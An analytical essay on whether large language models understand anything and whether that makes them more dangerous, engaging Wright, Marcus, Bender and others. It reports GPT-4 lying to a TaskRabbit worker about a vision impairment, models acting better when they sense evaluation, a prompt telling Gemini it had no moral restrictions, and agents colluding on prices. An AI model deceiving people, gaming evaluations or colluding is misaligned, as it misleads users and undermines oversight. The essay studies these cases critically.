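Wright's favorite evidence comes from conversation. *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"*, which Wright published, records his 2023 classroom test. The model offered five possibilities for what the lovestruck classmate might feel, in this order: schadenfreude, opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety. Wright told the model that he would have stopped after the second. Naming several common emotions is easier than committing to the right one. Still, the model gave a reason for schadenfreude that was specific to the situation, which was that the girlfriend might reconsider the relationship.

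The listener who pressed Wright on patterns thought the model had simply matched elements of the story to texts that use the word. A single conversation can't rule that out, and the model did less well in another exchange in the same transcript. Wright described a woman crying on a curb near some police cars. She insisted that she hadn't meant to do it, although she knew the person she was talking to thought it must have been deliberate. The model guessed sensibly that a quarrel had ended in unintended harm. But it made a mistake in tracking who believes what, which is the core of theory of mind. It listed "this couldn't possibly have been an accident" as one of the woman's own claims, when she was describing what someone else believed.

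Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether someone can recognize that another person holds a mistaken belief. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate," and the test-taker must say what someone who can't see inside will think it contains. Michal Kosinski gave such tasks to successive OpenAI models. According to the scores Wright quoted in his NonZero Newsletter essay, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent, a version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski compared these scores to those of children between three and a half and seven. Wright was most impressed that no one had designed the models to solve such tasks.

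Gilson (2023) reported in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* that Marcus and his frequent co-author Ernest Davis suggested the models might have memorized the answers from articles about these tests. Kosinski replied that he had written his own versions so that the models would not have seen them. This addresses copied wording, but a model could still have learned the puzzle's usual structure and answer.

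Tomer Ullman tested for that in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still said that the person would expect chocolate. Marcus gives a similar example, in which Google's AI search summary advised people who see their best friend kissing his own wife to stay calm and avoid immediate confrontation. Stories about a friend's kiss usually involve somebody else's wife, and the summary seems to have followed that pattern even though the friend was kissing his own.

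Kosinski's study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, used a much stricter test. Each of the 40 tasks now included control scenarios in which the person's belief was true, along with reversed versions of every scenario. A model had to get all eight scenarios right to earn credit for the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent, which is about the level of six-year-olds.

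GPT-3.5's drop from 90 percent to 20 percent supports Marcus and Davis's suspicion about the early results, since the model lost much of its success once the usual answer was sometimes wrong. GPT-4's result is harder to explain this way, because a model that relied on the usual answer would have failed nearly every task. Neither result shows how a model reaches its answers, but two models released a few months apart differed so much that it seems a mistake to ask whether LLMs in general have theory of mind.

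### Tom Cruise's mother

Wright's own example of a gap in machine understanding comes from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. They found that a model that has learned that A is B often can't work out that B is A. When they asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, it correctly named the parent of a given celebrity 79 percent of the time, but the celebrity child of a given parent only 33 percent of the time. They illustrated this with Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

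This may be a failure of recall rather than logic. A commenter on Nonzero pointed out that people may also find it easier to name a state from its capital than a capital from its state. Another noted that the tested models could answer the reversed question when the conversation included the original fact. They could therefore make the inference, but training had stored the fact in a way that made it hard to retrieve in reverse. The result still supports Marcus's view of how LLMs store facts, because someone with a proper record of the Cruise family could read it in both directions.

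The Cruise example is no longer a useful test. It became so famous that many sentences online now name Pfeiffer's son, and a model that answers correctly today may have been trained on one of them. A fair test would need facts that appear in the training data in only one direction.

Hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence, raise a similar issue. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that attributed many invented books to real authors. Marcus argues that a system with a proper world model would connect authors to the books they wrote. Such errors are good evidence that models lack dependable knowledge of particular facts, but much weaker evidence that they lack concepts, since inventing a plausible novel for a real author takes some idea of what novels are. There are also signs that models can detect gaps in their own knowledge.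 Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found features related to how confident a model is in its knowledge of a person or thing. If so, some hallucinations may occur because a model doesn't use information it has.

### A proof that was not in the training data

The broadest claim against LLMs is that they fail outside the patterns in their training data. Mathematics used to supply some of the best examples. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) argued that models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on. His evidence included a model that still made frequent mistakes on large numbers after training on 50 million arithmetic records. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he scoffed at the idea that AI would "solve physics" with systems that couldn't manage the eight-piece Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle.

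On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof was in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Aaronson (2026) mocked the old "stochastic parrots" label in his headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers missed the irony and criticized him for insulting the machines.

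Claude can't have copied this proof, because there was none to copy. The general claim that models fail beyond their training data is therefore false. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing," but stressed that a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months. He doubted that current AI could have done it alone. This is a fair point about credit and the models' independence, but Claude's share of the work still wasn't parroting, since Alpöge had no finished proof to dictate.

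Marcus had raised a deeper doubt in October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might just be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not generalize beyond fields where a computer can check the answers. Lean is a rule-based program of the kind that Marcus thinks LLMs need, so he can claim some support from its success. But Lean only accepts or rejects the steps it receives. Checking random steps would never lead to the Riemann hypothesis, so something had to propose ideas worth checking.

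It is harder to say whether those ideas involved understanding, partly because people have had trouble understanding the proof. Marcus gave its length as 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge later said this was a joke and the real number was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is a view about the purpose of mathematics. The proof could fail their standard and still be correct, and even if no human could follow it, we wouldn't know from that what Claude understood. To find out, researchers would have to look at how the model represented the problem while it worked.

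Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* described how new versions of GPT soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus replied that the underlying problem, the lack of models of the world, remained. He may be right, because a company can fix individual errors without fixing their cause. But if fixing errors doesn't count against his theory, new errors are only weak evidence for it. Vafa's experiment with closed streets suggests a better test, which is to find a task that a current model does almost perfectly, change one fact about the situation, and see whether the model can still do it.

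## Does machine understanding make AI more dangerous?

Wright wants people to take AI more seriously and wants its development to slow down. Machine understanding supports his case because it underlies his forecast that AI will keep improving, his doubt that anyone can predict what it will do, and his fear of machines that can read people. He also uses it to answer an investor who thinks AI is too limited to need much regulation.

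### Will the models keep improving?

Wright told Rozenshtein that people who grasp why the current approach works will expect the advances to continue. Natural selection took millions of years to build the brain's equipment for representing meaning and detecting edges, and training takes far less time to produce something that does similar jobs. He sees no limit in principle to the mental machinery that networks can reproduce "given the right data." As an example, he said Mark Zuckerberg was training AI on his workers' keystrokes, which could let it replace them.

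That condition matters because, although networks have recovered some human abilities, the right data for the rest may not exist. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Wright raised a related doubt, that a model trained on human writing might never get beyond the smartest human. Labenz answered with systems that learned from something other than human writing. AlphaGo improved by playing the board game Go against itself, and other networks predict the shapes of proteins, which no person can do by studying the sequence. In June 2026, Wright told Rozenshtein that AI had proved theorems no human had managed to prove, which makes a human ceiling look less likely. Wright and Labenz also agreed that machines merely as good as the best people would transform society, and Wright pointed out that anyone could make unlimited copies of them.

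The reviewer at Finite Ape objects to Wright's description of training as a kind of evolution. Natural selection can only act on variants that already exist, whereas a training algorithm calculates which way to adjust each connection. The reviewer is right about the mechanism, but this does little to weaken the forecast, because a process that calculates the direction of improvement should find useful structures faster than one that depends on chance mutations.

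The forecast doesn't depend on whether LLMs understand anything, however. Someone who thinks they understand nothing could expect the same growth from their record in mathematics and programming. Wright offers an explanation for the trend, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will come next, or when.

### Abilities nobody planned

Among the optimists, Wright most wants to answer Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Wright describes LeCun as holding that researchers understand their models so well that humanity need not worry about large, dark surprises. Wright responds with three surprises: cognitive empathy, the ability to write computer code, and "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. He writes that these skills first emerged as byproducts of training, and that engineers deliberately improved them only afterward.

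Finite Ape disputes the example of code. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of GPT-3, was available in mid-2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. Even the original GPT-3 had trained on text that included perhaps millions of lines of code, and it could hardly have predicted that text well without learning some programming. The reviewer complains more generally that Wright's conclusions rely heavily on mystery and fear.

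An ability can be easy to explain afterward and still surprise the people who built the system, so the best evidence for LeCun's position would be a record of accurate predictions that researchers wrote down before training.

A system can also surprise people because it understands too little. The networks trained on taxi directions looked reliable until some streets closed. A network with an accurate map of New York would have been easier to predict. Concepts inside a model can also make it easier to control, because engineers can look for and adjust them, as Anthropic did with a model's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. So unpredictability is a reason to worry about AI, but it isn't clear that more understanding makes AI less predictable.

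### The TaskRabbit lie

Wright links understanding to danger more directly through cognitive empathy. LeCun's reassurance depends on people understanding AI well enough to stay in control. Wright replies that AIs may come to understand people better than people understand them, which would matter a great deal if the two ever competed for influence. His main example is GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker.

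Wright credits the experiment to researchers at Microsoft. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it was done by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested the model before its release. Microsoft researchers published a separate paper on GPT-4 around the same time, so Wright may have confused the two.

His version also leaves out how much the testers helped GPT-4. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes that help. The testers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images. They gave it a TaskRabbit account and a fake name, Mary Brown, and instructed it to hire a human. GPT-4 wrote commands, which a researcher carried out in a web browser. When it encountered a CAPTCHA while logging in to a website, it proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint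 that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and then told him it had a vision impairment. He solved a second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA timed out before GPT-4 submitted the answer. The system card reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication, meaning it could not copy itself and keep running without human help.

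*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, stresses how much humans were involved but notes that the lie was the model's own choice. Finite Ape objects that the written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why GPT-4 lied, especially since the researchers' setup asked GPT-4 to write it. But the lie is evidence even without the reasoning, because GPT-4 had read that it could not process images and presented this as a difficulty a human might have. That takes some sensitivity to what the listener will believe, though GPT-4 could have picked up the excuse from text about blind people and CAPTCHAs. In later tests for what researchers call scheming, several models behaved more as their evaluators wanted when they had evidence that they were being evaluated.

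### Are the models unusually persuasive?

Wright says that a number of studies have found LLMs more persuasive than humans, and that in one of them AI also made better use of background information about its targets. His description matches a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes. In the experiment, 900 people faced either GPT-4 or a human persuader. When GPT-4 had personal information about the other side, its success rate was 64.4 percent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. The two figures are consistent with a single result, though the second sounds much more dramatic. Raising even odds by 81.2 percent gives 1.812 to 1, or a 64.4 percent chance.

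Other research is less favorable to Wright. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which tailoring a message to the individual added little to a strong generic prompt. It also describes experiments in which a chatbot asked people to give to charity. The chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they gave.

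*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also tested appeals for donations. Appeals written by LLMs did better than those written by humans. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not the first. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

A model with cognitive empathy should be more persuasive when it tailors its message to the person. If a generic message works about as well, the models' persuasiveness probably comes mostly from something else, such as fluent writing and a large supply of arguments. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also summarizes a study of 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, which points to two other influences, additional training and prompting. Still, a list of someone's personal details is a poor substitute for following what they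 believe as they talk, so the results don't rule out an advantage from inferring what people think.

Wright's worry also doesn't require AI to beat the best human persuaders. A political campaign can employ only so many people to talk to voters, but a chatbot that is only as persuasive as those people could talk to millions of voters at once.

### From limited AI to light regulation

Wright said on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants very little AI regulation and sees no reason to slow down, because Casado thinks AI is less powerful and advancing less quickly than people say. In a passage Wright read aloud, Casado said that a language model learns the structure of text, which has "nothing to do with underlying meaning."

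Labenz, who had debated Casado on his own podcast, thought Casado's position was harder to determine. Casado accepted that models contain concepts engineers can use, but emphasized that the models had learned those concepts from people. He also argued that nobody can predict the world without simulating it in full. Labenz replied that protein-folding networks already get good answers while skipping most of a simulation's steps.

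Wright partly agreed with Casado about systems trained only on text. But even if Casado were right about every model, his policy wouldn't follow, because software can shut down a power station without understanding it. A government deciding whether to regulate a system needs to know what the system can do, who can use it and what it has access to.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds a similar mistake among left-wing writers who dismiss LLMs as autocomplete. It argues that if AI is fake, there is nothing to do except expose the myth or wait for the financial bubble to burst. That may describe the thinking at some of the magazines it quotes, but several of Wright's critics want governments to do more about AI because they think it works badly.

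### Skeptics who worry and believers who don't

An early segment of Wright's 2024 podcast with Marcus is titled "Are Gary's views on AI paradoxical?" His views can seem paradoxical because he says that LLMs lack a proper understanding of the world, yet he has signed a public letter of concern about AI and testified about its oversight before the US Senate.

Marcus had already explained in 2023, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, why he sees no contradiction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Marcus worried about what he called "Mediocre AI," meaning unreliable AI that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. He was not worried about losing control of an AGI in the near term. In his view, power matters more than intelligence and often depends on access, so a single idiot with the nuclear codes could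 destroy the world. He expected criminals and terrorists to use LLMs for fraud and propaganda, and he too cited the CAPTCHA episode, because a model that can trick one person can cause a lot of trouble in the wrong hands.

Marcus's position has changed little. At an event in December 2025, covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that "you can't really align" LLMs, meaning that nobody can reliably make them do what people intend. He connected this to their lack of knowledge about the world, so for him poor understanding is itself one of the dangers. He worries more about misuse than extinction, but he doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction. Metacast's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* is a debate over whether the probability of doom is about 50 percent or less than 1 percent.

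Hanna and Bender also deny that LLMs understand anything, but they think talk of extinction does harm. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. They want regulators to focus on wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing and health care.

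Bender and Hanna also reject the usual division between boosters, who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and doomers, who expect it to kill everyone. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that both groups hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end," since both treat powerful AI as imminent and inevitable. She also objects to language that credits machines with what people did. The TaskRabbit story supports her objection, because the popular version leaves out the researcher who operated the browser and supplied the hint.

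Bender and Hanna's examples of present harm are serious, but they undermine the use of AI's lack of understanding as a reason to dismiss future harm. If a system that understands nothing can help put an innocent person in jail, a lack of understanding doesn't make a system safe. Bender and Hanna need another reason to think larger disasters are unlikely, such as evidence that the systems are too incompetent to cause them.

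Some people who take the models' inner workings seriously are fairly relaxed about the danger. In *Inside the Mind of AI*, Wright (2024) interviewed Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, which develops open-source models. The episode opens with Belrose's "low score on the AI doomer test" and covers teaching concepts to LLMs, making them unlearn concepts, and how to change an AI's "mind." These views are compatible, since someone who can find and remove a model's concepts has a reason to think people can control it.

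| | On understanding | On danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | LLMs have key elements of it | AI is moving too fast, and he can't rule out a takeover |
| Marcus | LLMs lack reliable models of the world | Unreliable AI with wide access is already dangerous |
| Bender and Hanna | LLMs have none | Present harms are serious, and extinction is a distraction |
| Casado, as Wright reports him | LLMs learn the structure of text | AI needs very little regulation |
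| LeCun | LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a view Marcus shares | People know the models well enough to avoid disaster, as Wright reports him |
| Belrose | LLMs contain concepts that people can add or remove | Low level of concern about doom |

Marcus and LeCun have similar doubts about LLMs but very different levels of concern, while Wright shares many of Marcus's fears despite disagreeing with him about understanding. Wright told Rozenshtein that he gives rogue AI so much space in his book partly because readers need more persuading. He is more certain that AI will soon disrupt jobs, relationships and security. He also worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. None of these concerns depends on whether Searle was right.

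### What understanding adds to behavior

Wright made a similar point in 2023 in his NonZero Newsletter essay on cognitive empathy. He wrote that "it's the behavior that matters" for judging the size of the coming "AI storm." A successful lie, for example, does the same damage whether or not the liar understands it.

Whether a model understands anything matters for judging how dangerous it is only because we don't know how it would behave in every situation. Tests cover a few situations, and a claim about understanding is partly a prediction about the others. Suppose the TaskRabbit worker had known from the start that he was working for a robot. A model that had merely learned to give excuses about CAPTCHAs might still have claimed to have poor eyesight, while one that kept track of his beliefs would not have told that lie, since it would have been pointless. The second model would also be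 the more dangerous deceiver, because it could adjust its lies to what each person knew. Researchers can tell the two kinds of model apart by changing the story, as Ullman did when he made the popcorn bag transparent.

A model's behavior is also weak evidence of its aims when the prompt invites that behavior. *The God Test* includes an exchange in which Anuja Uppuluri, a student who had founded an AI safety group, told Google's Gemini that it no longer had any moral restrictions, then asked how it felt about humanity and requested a detailed plan. The reviewer at Finite Ape dismisses the menacing answer as role-play, because the prompt reads like the start of a science fiction story. A model with no hostile aims could have written the same thing, so we can infer little from it about what Gemini would do in ordinary use.

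Understanding may reduce some risks. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Labenz was struck by how well LLMs understand human values and ethics, though he warned against taking this for granted. A model that understands what people care about is less likely to hurt them by misreading an instruction. But it won't necessarily put their interests first, since a good con artist also knows what his victims care about. So whether understanding makes a model safer or more dangerous depends on what training has led it to pursue.

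Wright's newer argument is about those aims. In his June 2026 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, he said customers don't really want perfectly honest AI. They will want an agent that hides their weak position in a negotiation, presents them favorably on social media and knows how to win over powerful people. Companies that sell such agents will do well, so the market could favor deception even if no model developed it during training. Labenz pointed to early signs in Vending-Bench, a business simulation in which AI agents had colluded on prices.

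Price-fixing by AI agents would cost customers just as much if the agents didn't understand what money was. Understanding would matter more when someone tried to stop the scheme, because an agent that could work out what an investigator knew would be better at hiding it.
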